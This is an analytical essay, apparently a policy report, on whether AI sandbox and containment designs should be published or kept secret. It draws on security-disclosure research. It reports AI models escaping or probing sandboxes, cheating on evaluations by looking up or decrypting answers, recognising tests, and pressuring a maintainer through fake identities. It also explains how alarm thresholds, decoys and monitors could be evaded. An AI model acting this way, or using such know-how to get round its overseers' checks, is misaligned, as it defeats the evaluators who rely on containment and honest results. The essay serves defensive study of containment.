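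A patent would let anyone study a containment method and look for mistakes in it, but evaluators would need permission to use it. This would usually apply even to an evaluator that had invented the same method independently. If the method were kept as a trade secret instead, that evaluator could use its own version freely, but outsiders could not check the original. The vendor would also have to bind every customer and auditor to confidentiality, which would make it harder to warn others about a fault.

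Patents do not suit containment well. Applications are usually published eighteen months after filing, a long wait in a field where AISI's toolkit began to look outdated within a year. Many sandboxes combine well-known parts and may not be inventive enough to qualify, and some countries restrict software patents. Trade secrecy suits live configuration, which has to stay confidential anyway. An organisation that wants its method to remain free to use can publish it, since others generally cannot patent what is already public. It can still hold the copyright in its code, which stops others from copying the code but not from using the idea behind it.

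### Does containment give a laboratory an edge?

Unlike Irregular or Straiker, a laboratory earns its money from models, so it loses no sales by giving its sandbox away. But better containment could still give it an advantage over its rivals. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had to review its workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. Anthropic suspended hacking tests by outside firms, and some of its higher-risk training environments were still off at the end of August. A laboratory with containment good enough to keep working might have gained several weeks on both.

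The laboratories' behaviour suggests that they don't value this advantage much. Four rivals hired the same vendor. Anthropic could have privately sent outside testers the rules it asks them to follow, but it published them, so any competitor can adopt them for free. One is that testers should first have the model search the sandbox for weaknesses, under close human supervision and without internet access. Another is that they should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.

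Sharing has also helped labs learn from one another. Anthropic used details that OpenAI had published about the Hugging Face incident to build simulations for its own models. A lab also has some interest in its rivals' safety, because an accident at one lab can disrupt work at others, as OpenAI's did at Anthropic.

Much of the secrecy probably protects other things. Some of OpenAI's detectors read its models' internal activity, so a full description of them could reveal how the models work. A map of a laboratory's network could help thieves steal its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. These are good reasons to withhold live configurations and parts of the monitoring system, but much weaker reasons to withhold the general plan of a sandbox or a rule about who may stop a test. A laboratory could usually publish those after removing the sensitive details, though that would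 take time.

### Complaints about selling, and the vendors' replies

Critics worry that small evaluators won't be able to afford good containment. In the pricing example, the vendor can reply that the system wouldn't exist without the laboratories' money, and that tiered prices would make it affordable for small evaluators. Cloud companies can also rent out sandboxes by the hour, but a rented sandbox doesn't come with someone who understands dangerous tests. The specialists seem to be seeking larger customers. Chandrasekar and Actis invite AI laboratories, computing providers and the largest cloud companies to contact Straiker.

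A vendor may also profit from describing its incidents vaguely. A precise report helps customers compare the vendor with its competitors and may help victims bring a claim. In theory, buyers can discourage vagueness by assuming the worst of any vendor that withholds details, since vendors with good records would then have a reason to publish them. But this fails if customers demand confidentiality or keep buying anyway.

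Irregular said in its postmortem that it had no evidence of a breach of its customers' systems. Woodward, the computer scientist who criticised the postmortem, told The Record that the statement was probably true but could mislead in context because it did not cover the outside companies the models had attacked. The statement might reassure customers while giving those companies little information.

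Irregular told its critics that it had fixed the problems. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that it also promised to document its tests better and share information faster. Irregular defended the use of controlled internet access in some tests, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may be less realistic. This is a reasonable argument for allowing access on purpose, but it does not excuse leaving a connection open by mistake.

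The risk of depending on a few suppliers is a harder objection for vendors to answer. If the leading developers all rely on one vendor, a fault, price rise or bankruptcy at that vendor could interrupt all their tests at once. Vendors can reply that one skilled supplier may be safer than several mediocre ones, and that companies such as Straiker are already entering the market.

Customers can also make it easier to switch vendors. An evaluator that uses Inspect's free package chooses its cloud company with a single setting, so it can move a simple test from Modal to Daytona with little work. Replacing Irregular would take longer, because its tests come with its platform. Published requirements such as Anthropic's may help, because a new vendor can learn what a large customer will expect before it spends anything on building a sandbox.

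## Does publication help attackers, or models trying to get out?

A company that keeps its sandbox design secret may want to stop rivals from copying it or attackers from studying it. The law professor Peter Swire treats these as separate motives in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. The distinction is useful because a secret can protect a company's sales without making anyone safer.

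Secrecy about containment is meant to hinder both human attackers and the models being tested. People may want to steal a model's weights or sabotage a test so that a dangerous model looks safe, and a model may try to get around its limits. Human attackers start outside the test environment, but they can study published material for months and choose when to attack. The model is already inside and has working tools, but it often has only hours or days and normally remembers nothing from earlier runs.

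### What has to stay secret

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out rules for military ciphers. The best known, called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change the key every day, but it can't hide the workings of a machine that thousands of soldiers use, and it may need years to replace the machine once the enemy has captured one.

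The principle is that designers should assume their opponent has read the whole design. An evaluator can follow it and still keep the design private.

Passwords and access tokens are the closest thing to a key in containment, and the Australian advice to use short-lived credentials amounts to changing the key often. A rule that blocks all outgoing connections doesn't need to be secret, because it works even if the agent knows about it. Machine addresses make a poor key, since anyone who gets inside can usually find them. Monitoring rules are harder to classify. An agent that knew an alarm sounded after 50 failed connections could stop at 49, so the threshold works partly like a key. The operator can change the threshold in a minute, but replacing the general method of monitoring takes much longer.

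The firm of six could check its environment by asking what it would have to change if every document about the environment leaked. The design satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle if new passwords and a few new alarm settings would be enough. If the firm would have to rebuild the network, then the network's safety depends on keeping the design secret.

### Swire's model of disclosure

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asks when computer security experts are right to say "there is no security through obscurity" and when the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships" is right instead. Disclosure can help attackers by pointing out a weakness they would otherwise have missed, but it can also help defenders by teaching them a repair or alerting more of them to the problem.

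Disclosure's benefit to defenders and its benefit to attackers can each be small or large, which gives four cases. In what Swire calls the open source paradigm, disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little. In the military paradigm, it helps attackers a lot and defenders little. The information sharing paradigm covers disclosures that help both sides a lot. In the public domain, disclosure changes little for anyone because the information is already easy to find.

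The table applies the model to containment. Its ratings are judgements, as Swire's model ranks the effects without putting numbers on them.

| | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Swire's paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Low | High, especially for beginners | Open source |
| Designs and code | Low, if the barriers do not depend on secrecy | High | Open source |
| Live configuration | High | Low, because other evaluators have different machines | Military |
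| Known unfixed flaws | High | High, if defenders can act on the warning | Information sharing |
| Incident records | Low, after the repair and without the method of attack | High | Open source |

Secrecy works best against a first attack. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser may well fall in once, but afterwards he knows where the pit is and can tell his friends. Hiding a defence is therefore less useful if there are many attacks, if attackers learn a lot from each one, and if they talk to one another. It is more useful if the defender can change the defence between attacks. Secrecy protects firewalls and mass-market software poorly because attackers can easily try again and again.

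An evaluation may involve thousands of attempts, but if the model forgets each run, a decoy password that raises an alarm when an agent uses it could work as well in the thousandth run as in the first. This stops being true if agents can leave messages for one another, as OpenAI's did, or during training, where a model that earns a reward by avoiding the decoy becomes more likely to avoid it next time. If somebody publishes an account of the decoy, later models may also have read about it before their first run. Operators can guard against this by regularly changing decoys and alarm rules and never publishing the current ones.

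A hidden camera stays useful longer than a hidden pit because a trespasser can walk past the camera many times without noticing it. Swire points out that the trespasser may infer the camera exists if the defender later publishes its pictures. An incident report that specifies which action set off which alarm reveals the monitoring in much the same way. Evaluators can usually tell each other how long the activity went unnoticed without disclosing the rule that caught it.

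The hard part is judging how much attackers learn. The Shostack + Friends blog post *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) argues that this is harder than Swire had allowed, and that a defender who underestimates it will make bad decisions. Swire agreed in the comments that it is often hard to estimate. AISI's OpenClaw experiment is a recent example, in which the agent worked out whose sandbox it was in despite the institute's countermeasures.

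Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many outside users, no channel reaches only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them to adopt a defence. This describes small evaluators well, but not teams inside a large laboratory, because the laboratory knows who they are and can tell them what to install. Organisations may also keep too much secret. In a 2001 draft, Swire expects this of companies with monopoly power and of government agencies, which face no competition, though AISI is a government body and has published a great deal.

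### When openness helps both sides equally

Publishing a design lets friendly reviewers find its flaws faster, but it does the same for attackers. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, proved in 2002 that under ideal conditions the two effects cancel out. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, starts from a standard result about software reliability. After people have spent *t* hours finding and fixing flaws in a large system, its failure rate is about

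*K* / *t*

where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Suppose that hiding the code makes every flaw *λ* times harder to find. If the testers had the code and the attackers do not, only the attackers slow down, and the failure rate drops to *K*/(*λt*). But if the testers also had to work without the code, their *t* hours achieved only as much as *t*/*λ* hours with it. They left behind a system that is *λ* times easier to break, the attackers are *λ* times slower at breaking it, and the failure rate is *K*/*t* again.

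Keeping a sandbox's design secret slows mainly the attackers, because the engineers who build it can read its code either way. Anderson quotes an estimate that *λ* lies between 3 and 5 for mature software. If it is 5, a secret design with 100 hours of testing by its makers is as safe as a published one with 500 hours of friendly testing. The firm of six has so little time for testing that a few outside reviewers might increase the total fivefold. A laboratory that constantly attacks its own sandbox with its best models could hardly get five times as much testing by inviting strangers to help.

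Anderson expects the makers' own testing to matter little for a large commercial product, because tens of thousands of outsiders soon test it far more. Few sandboxes have that many users. On the other hand, the calculation covers only the safety of the design's owner, not that of everyone who could copy a published design.

The theorem also assumes that flaws are numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that somebody repairs each one immediately. But repairs can be slow. Anderson cites a study of IBM's mainframe operating systems in which the company fixed faults the eighth time customers reported them. Users who rarely update a sandbox similarly give attackers more time to exploit its flaws after publication.

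Flaws can also be related, so one published attack can lead to many others. For around 20 years, banks had protected cash-machine PINs with special processors that got little attention outside the payment industry. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had probably kept the processors safer while also letting a weak design survive for two decades, so it matters whether a design's owner can replace it.

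### Is AI research different from ordinary software?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn AI researchers not to assume that computer security's norms of openness will suit their field. A software flaw is often easy to fix, and the fix spreads quickly over the internet, but many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse on balance in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

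Containment is mostly computer security, so their conclusion only partly applies. Sandbox fixes usually reach users as software updates. The exception is an agent that tries to manipulate people, like the one in AISI's test that used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, because changing a sandbox's code would not make maintainers harder to persuade.

Their framework is useful anyway. On the attackers' side, the questions are whether they would get the knowledge without publication and whether they could use it. Publication matters most to attackers who could apply an idea but could not have discovered it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. A state intelligence service probably doesn't need METR's manual to understand a sandbox, and an unskilled attacker could do little with the manual. A competent criminal group might save some time by reading it. Shevlane and Dafoe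 advise researchers to consider all the likely wrongdoers, since thinking only of the most capable makes the risk easy to dismiss.

Under the framework, the benefit to defenders depends on whether they would have the knowledge anyway, how many people would work on a solution, and how easily the solution could reach everyone who needs it. A public guide therefore helps small evaluators more than large laboratories.

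Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how easily defensive knowledge can be used for attack. A plan for a network barrier is of limited use to an attacker if the barrier is sound, but a detector can help an attacker avoid detection. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and a system that detects them. When they first screened Grover's articles with the detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect. Someone with a copy of a laboratory's trained monitor could practise evading it in the same way. Evaluators should therefore protect the monitor itself as they do their live configuration, but they can safely publish general advice on what to monitor.

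### A flaw that owners could not cheaply fix

Arguments for disclosure tend to assume that defenders can fix the weaknesses they learn about. In January 2003 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Labs, published a weakness that most defenders could not fix. Many offices, schools and apartment buildings use locks that open with either their own key or a master key. Blaze showed that a person with one ordinary key and access to its lock could, with little skill, make the master key to the whole system. In *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, Blaze (2003) told owners that the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Some lock designs resisted the attack, but they were not in wide commercial use.

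Blaze had spent some months privately telling locksmiths, police and security specialists about the weakness. He went public because he had evidence that the details were also circulating among criminals. Locksmiths sent him angry letters, most of which said both that everyone already knew about the weakness and that it was too dangerous to publish. In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, Blaze (2003) reports hearing that the trade had known about it for over half a century without warning its customers. Meanwhile, the safer designs had sold poorly because customers did not know why they might need one.

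If Blaze's informants were right, secrecy did little good, since many attackers knew about the weakness and most owners did not. But his publication, which reached the business pages of *The New York Times*, must also have taught the weakness to some people who would never have worked it out. Blaze gives no count of break-ins before or after, so we can't tell from this case whether publication prevented more crime than it caused.

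Owners could at least reduce the danger. Blaze suggested keeping individual keys in a locked cabinet instead of using a master key, or giving each department its own master key so that one copied key would not open every lock. Owners needed to know that the locks were weak to decide on such measures, but not how to make a master key.

For example, a widely used processor could turn out to have a containment flaw with no cheap repair. Evaluators would be better off than Blaze's building owners because they can postpone a dangerous test, which may be expensive but takes effect at once. A public warning could name the affected product and the kinds of test to postpone, while only the people working on a remedy were told how to exploit the flaw. A skilled attacker might still work that out from the warning, so this approach reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

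### How published text reaches a model

Published text about a model's containment may be in its training data, much of which developers collect from the internet, or the model may find it with a search tool during the test. Through training, the text can reach every later model, including those tested offline, but a model may remember a document only roughly, and its knowledge can be months out of date. A search gives it the current text word for word. CAISI points out that models can look up material published after their release, so filtering the training data cannot prevent them from finding it.

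The evidence that models look things up comes from research on cheating. In 2025 Hamin and Edelman reported that CAISI had used an AI tool to search its old test records and had people check the results. Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, many of which have solutions online. In at least 0.3% of the Cybench records, a model had succeeded by finding the answer on the internet. CAISI caught only two models doing this, OpenAI's o3 and its more capable successor GPT-5. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix faults in old versions of real software, and in at least 0.1% of its records a model had succeeded by looking at a newer version.

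Looking things up can affect scores by much more than these figures. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, cites an experiment by the evaluator Scale AI on models with search tools. The models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked their access to Hugging Face, which hosts many test questions and answers.

In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat in hacking tests, and that searching the internet for solutions was common. The technology news site The Decoder gives the rates, from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI counted all attempts while CAISI counted successes, so AISI's higher figures do not mean that cheating became far more common in a few months.

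OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records that the model identified the test it was taking as BrowseComp, which measures how well models find information online, and decrypted the answers. According to The Decoder, the test's public code included the password. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the password was the one thing to keep secret. In one set-up, Anthropic found 11 more solutions that the model had reached in unintended ways, then removed the leaks and ran those problems again. The model still solved eight of them, and its score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

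These cases all involve answers to test questions, which are more useful to a model than documents about containment because it can submit them directly. A model that finds its sandbox's manual still has to find a weakness and exploit it. None of these studies measured how often models look for such manuals or whether reading one helps them.

### Recognising a test

Published material might also help a model tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models questions designed to show whether they could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection would score 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and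 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than that company's older ones.

Some of this may be a reaction to writing style. In real conversations alone, about 11% of the variation in the ratings depended on which model had written the replies. The researchers corrected for part of this effect. They also asked the models directly, so the scores don't measure how often a model would wonder about being tested unprompted.

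A model that recognises a test may behave unusually well, which makes the result misleading. It may also behave worse than usual because it believes nothing it does is real, which is the greater danger for containment. In Irregular's exercises, for example, a model could correctly recognise a test and still be wrong about whether its actions could hurt anyone.

Publishing details of a test environment could make it easier for a model to recognise. However, Li and colleagues did not examine how much of the models' ability to recognise tests came from reading about them, and a model can find many clues in the test itself, such as an office network where nobody sends email.

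### Would strong models manage anyway?

Supporters of openness reply that a model capable enough to be dangerous can find weaknesses without reading about them, and there is good evidence for this. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents used unpublished flaws. In CAISI's records, the highest rate of successful cheating was 4.8%, on a partly private set of hacking tasks where models had found loopholes in the scoring for themselves. That is 16 times the rate at which models looked up answers on Cybench, though the tasks were too different for an exact comparison.

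This reply is weaker than it looks, because a model that has to find a weakness by trial and error gives the monitors more chances to notice it. A published design could show the model which attempts are not worth making. The time saved might also matter, because many evaluations last only a few days. As with people, the models that benefit are probably those of intermediate ability, since a weak model cannot use a published design and a very strong one may not need it. Nobody knows whether a new model falls in that range until it has been tested.

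A second reply is that a barrier is poor if it depends on the model's ignorance. AISI describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. The model tried to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure from a service outside the institute, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt might have succeeded if the infrastructure had not been built securely. A sound design stopped the model, and secrecy would have been little help against one so persistent. Secrecy can still add some protection to a sound design with little effort, but it becomes harmful when engineers rely on it and leave a weakness unfixed.

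Secrecy also keeps out people who could find mistakes. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation stated no clear preference, and CAISI discovered the difference only by reading transcripts that other evaluators had posted. Outsiders can't notice a wrong setting like this if every evaluator hides its records. Anderson says that evaluators paid by a vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product after its release, which suggests that private review is only a partial substitute for public review.

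Nobody has published a measurement of how much containment guidance, designs or incident records help attackers or models trying to get out. The closest evidence about human attackers is *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, which found that full disclosure of software flaws sped up attacks. But a specific flaw is far more useful to an attacker than a general sandbox design. Even indirect evidence about models is thin, because the research covers test answers and whether models recognize tests, rather than containment.

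Evaluators could fairly easily measure how much publication helps models get out. They could put a model in an isolated practice sandbox with known weaknesses, give it the public manual in half of the runs, and compare how often it gets out and how soon the monitors notice with and without the manual. The model may already have seen the manual in training, so a newly written one would give a cleaner result. Evaluators would also have to repeat the experiment with stronger models.

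### Markers, filters and gates

Authors who want people but not models to read a document can add a marker string, a unique sequence of characters that serves as a request to developers to leave the document out of training data. BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes one. People can also use the string to check a model's training data, because a model that can reproduce it has probably trained on text containing it. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that markers work only if developers know about them and choose to respect them.

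A marker also protects only the copies that carry it. A journalist who summarises a marked sandbox manual, or an engineer who quotes it on a forum, will rarely include the string. A marker does not stop a model from finding the document with a search tool either, although whoever runs the test could block pages that contain the string. Adding a marker takes almost no effort, so evaluators may as well do it, but they should not publish anything on the assumption that it will work.

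Developers can instead filter training data by topic, which also catches unmarked summaries. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried this with text related to biological threats. Its paper *Deep Ignorance* describes a list of about 6,000 terms that rarely appear in other subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, around 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. A small AI model reviewed the rest. Checking for the terms took very little computing power.

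Material on containment would be harder to filter out of training data, because it uses the same terms as everyday software engineering, such as containers, permissions and network rules. A strict filter would remove much of what makes a model good at programming, and a loose one would miss most of the material. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* proposes a broad filter anyway, so that a powerful AI system would be less able to predict the measures people take against it. It acknowledges the objection that developers want AI models to help with safety research, and that a model that had never read any would be worse at it. OpenAI's use of its strongest models to attack its own containment is an example of such help.

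Turning off the internet during a test stops a model from looking things up, whatever has been published. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says the centre is moving its coding tests fully offline and limiting internet access in its hacking tests to software installation and a list of approved sites. Such limits can make a test less realistic, and they don't affect what the model learned in training.

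Gated access, giving material only to people who ask and qualify, can keep that material from both search tools and the programs that collect training data. CAISI suggests that test designers could share solutions only on request. It also encourages evaluators to share transcripts, or at least the settings they used, so that others can find mistakes. Evaluators could similarly publish the general design of their containment and an edited incident report, but share the details of current alarms and decoys only through gated access.

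Gated access is useful only if some people receive the material, and each of them might leak it. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is 9.6% with 10 recipients and 86.6% with 200. Leaked material can then reach search engines and training data like any other text. Gated access therefore suits a flaw that will be fixed within weeks much better than a design that evaluators expect to use for years.

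## What does the disclosure of software flaws teach?

The software industry has long kept flaws secret for a few weeks while someone fixes them. In its usual procedure, coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, then publishes it after a fix or a deadline. Evaluators could do the same when they find a flaw in a sandbox, but they would have to change parts of the procedure because a model inside the sandbox may find the flaw before it is fixed.

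### From secrecy to deadlines

In the late 1980s, people who found a software flaw usually reported it to the maker or to CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and waited for a fix. Makers had little reason to hurry while their customers did not know about the flaw. From 1993, impatient researchers posted flaws on a mailing list called Bugtraq, sometimes with working attack code. This practice, known as full disclosure, embarrassed makers into acting but gave attackers the details when everyone else got them.

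CERT/CC (2000) took a middle course when it announced on the Bugtraq mailing list in October that it would publish every flaw 45 days after receiving it, whether or not a fix existed. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, 45 days is already a tough deadline for a large organisation, and a shorter one would not help. Waiting indefinitely for a fix would not work either, because frustrated researchers often publish flaws themselves to put pressure on the maker. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, objected in *Government Technology* that attackers "don't need 45 days".

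Google gave makers longer, 90 days, when it founded Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, in 2014. Google Project Zero (2019) explained that when Google's researchers had reported flaws without a deadline, many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team at first applied the 90-day limit strictly. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) describes how the team exposed flaws in Apple and Microsoft products after the companies missed the deadline, then added a grace period. About five years later, makers were fixing 97.7% of the flaws on time, according to TechRadar's *Google Project Zero changes rules on revealing cyberattacks*.

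The table compares CERT/CC's current rules with those in Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*.

| | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 45 days | 90 days |
| If the maker releases a fix in time | The two sides can negotiate a date | Details appear 30 days after the fix |
| If the maker needs longer | Possible extension for hard changes, such as changes to a standard | Up to 14 more days, if a fix will be ready by then |
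| If attackers already use the flaw | Probably sooner | 7 days, with up to 3 more |

Project Zero's extra 30 days give users time to install the fix. In 2025 the team also began announcing, about a week after reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, without giving any details of the flaw. Willis (2025), the team's manager, presented this as a trial meant to shorten the delay before other companies that build on the product pass the fix to their own users. Anthropic learned about as little from OpenAI's first report on the Hugging Face incident, and that was enough for it to start its search.

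### Faster repairs, earlier attacks

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to measure how quickly software vendors released fixes. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet fixed a flaw was about 2.4 times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Immediate publication brought the fix forward by almost 29 days. Vendors were slower to fix flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, perhaps because CERT/CC had better contacts with them. The results held when Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) checked them against a second set of data in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*.

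A simple plot of the data in The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about evidence in software engineering, seems to show the opposite, that public flaws stayed unfixed for longer than private ones. One likely explanation is that finders tended to report the most severe flaws privately, and makers fixed those first. Arora and colleagues took severity into account, so their estimate is better evidence than the plot, but other differences between public and private flaws may have affected it.

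Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (2004), found that disclosure also made attacks more frequent, although the increase faded with time. In a 2006 follow-up, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found that releasing a fix for a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, presumably because attackers could work out the flaw from the fix.

Ransbotham and Mitra (2013), in *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, studied security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. After immediate disclosure, attacks started sooner and reached slightly more clients, but the total number of attacks fell slightly. Mitra and Ransbotham (2012), in *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks*, found that full disclosure also raised the risk of a first attack, compared with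 more limited disclosure. In their 2015 article, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, they added that full disclosure had a greater effect when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because defenders were busy.

The research on repairs is a good argument for a deadline that makers find credible, but it does not show whether 45 days is better than 90. The research on attacks supports withholding the details until users can protect themselves. It is weaker evidence about the harm done, because an alert records an attempt, which may have failed. All these studies use data from the 2000s, before AI could write an attack.

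Publishing a fix does not ensure that people install it. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* summarises a later study, which found that in about nine of 15 months, attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders repaired them.

### What a price does to reporting

Someone who finds a flaw can also sell it. Many software makers pay bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws privately. Brokers buy flaws and resell them or use them to protect their customers. Some, such as the Zero Day Initiative, also report each flaw to the maker. Others sell to governments, which use flaws for spying and police work and so do not want the maker to find out. Money was already changing computer security by 2009, when *Modeling the Security Ecosystem* mentioned its lure.

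Governments can often outbid software makers for flaws. In 2019 Zerodium, a broker with government customers, offered up to $2 million for a way into an iPhone, while Apple's top reward was about $1 million. A maker may not have to match the highest offer, because some people who find flaws would refuse to sell to a broker or would worry about the law. A flaw sold for secret use leaves everyone who runs the software exposed. The US government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to keep secret and which to report. The danger of keeping them secret became obvious in 2017, when criminals used a hacking tool leaked from the NSA to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world.

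Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities? Think Again*, modelled a company that pays people who find software flaws and warns only its subscribers. Without regulation, this market almost always did worse than a free service like CERT/CC, because the company could gain by letting details of the flaws leak, which harmed people who had not subscribed. The market did better if the company did not leak the details.

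Evidence from actual attacks is more favourable. In *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2012) used two years of security alerts and found that flaws sold through such programmes attracted fewer attacks, and that those attacks spread less. A well-run programme can evidently keep flaws secret, but a containment vendor that sold warnings only to subscribers would still have the incentive that worried Kannan and Telang.

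Paying for reports can also attract bad ones. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after receiving many worthless AI-written reports.

The six-person firm in the earlier example would have a more ordinary reason to keep quiet, because it earns its fee by finishing a test. If stopping to report a flaw in the sandbox takes three days, the developer that hired the firm could pay for that time. The payment need only cover the firm's loss. The developer should not get exclusive use of the report in return, since the sandbox's other users would then remain exposed to the flaw.

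### PHP's secret leaks

Coordinated disclosure came under strain in October 2026 over two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a stranger take control of a web server. Developers had seen the first signs of one flaw in 2024, but they knew of no way to exploit it and could not agree on a fix. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure".

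On 11 August 2026, OpenAI and the security firm Calif separately reported the flaw, and Calif had a way to exploit it. The fix came out 71 days later and changed 390 files, according to *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026). CERT/CC's 45-day deadline would have expired on 25 September, the day the developers opened the proposed fix for review, though CERT/CC might have allowed more time for such a difficult change. Project Zero's 90-day deadline would have left enough time for the fix.

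Many organisations had to know about the PHP flaws in advance. Most people get PHP from a distributor such as Debian or Red Hat, and each distributor had to prepare its own version of the fix. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, reports that firewall companies also received early notice so they could protect sites that were slow to update. Close to 100 vendors were working under an embargo, an agreement to publish nothing before a set date, in this case 22 October.

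The secret came out on 20 October through anonymous posts and screenshots, and the security firm watchTowr then confirmed it publicly. PHP brought the release forward by a day. Chainguard, which distributes ready-made software packages, published its fixed versions more than six hours before PHP did.

Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, describes the dispute that followed. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other security companies had confirmed attacks using the flaw. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that people had only been probing and trying. Barnes sides with Adermann, arguing that somebody is always probing. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, but the PHP Foundation had found no working attack before the release.

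Lorenc also made a stronger argument, that keeping a flaw secret delays attackers less than it used to if AI can easily find it. After a researcher hinted that something was coming in PHP, Chainguard found the same flaw in one night by giving an AI model a basic prompt. Volker Dusch, who worked with the PHP security team, told Barnes that anyone can also now turn a fix into an attack much faster than before.

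The damage was smaller than many people feared. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concluded that website owners had largely avoided a wave of mass hacking. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the security industry had overreacted. That is hard to judge, because the alarm made people update their servers.

The leak made the advice worse. Daubois found that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details people needed. The most commonly recommended settings change protected against only one of the two flaws, the one that had caused less alarm. An evaluator who sees that a warning about a sandbox has leaked should therefore ask the maintainers to publish correct instructions at once, even if the fix is not ready.

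PHP's developers did something like this two days after the release, when another flaw became public without a fix. They told users which setting to turn off in the meantime. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the fix was still pending on 19 November. Dusch considered this flaw minor in comparison.

### More reports than anyone can handle

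A deadline for fixing a flaw works only if someone has time to meet it, and AI now finds flaws faster than people fix them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives security researchers and software makers access to its models to look for flaws. Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings by 2 November 2026, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Its public ledger listed 7,349 of them, or 5,276 excluding 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. Maintainers had fixed 217 of these 5,276 and had received reports of another 4,866. Anthropic had not yet reported the remaining 193.

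VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that the backlog grew quickly in the eight weeks to 2 November, when Anthropic added 11,813 findings and the number of recorded fixes rose by 15. But the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find in their own software and fix quietly, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing*. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed.

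Checking the findings takes people's time. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's staff had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Anthropic now lets maintainers ask for a scan and check the results themselves, which moves some of the work to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 in his November count, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor, and nine still needed assessment.

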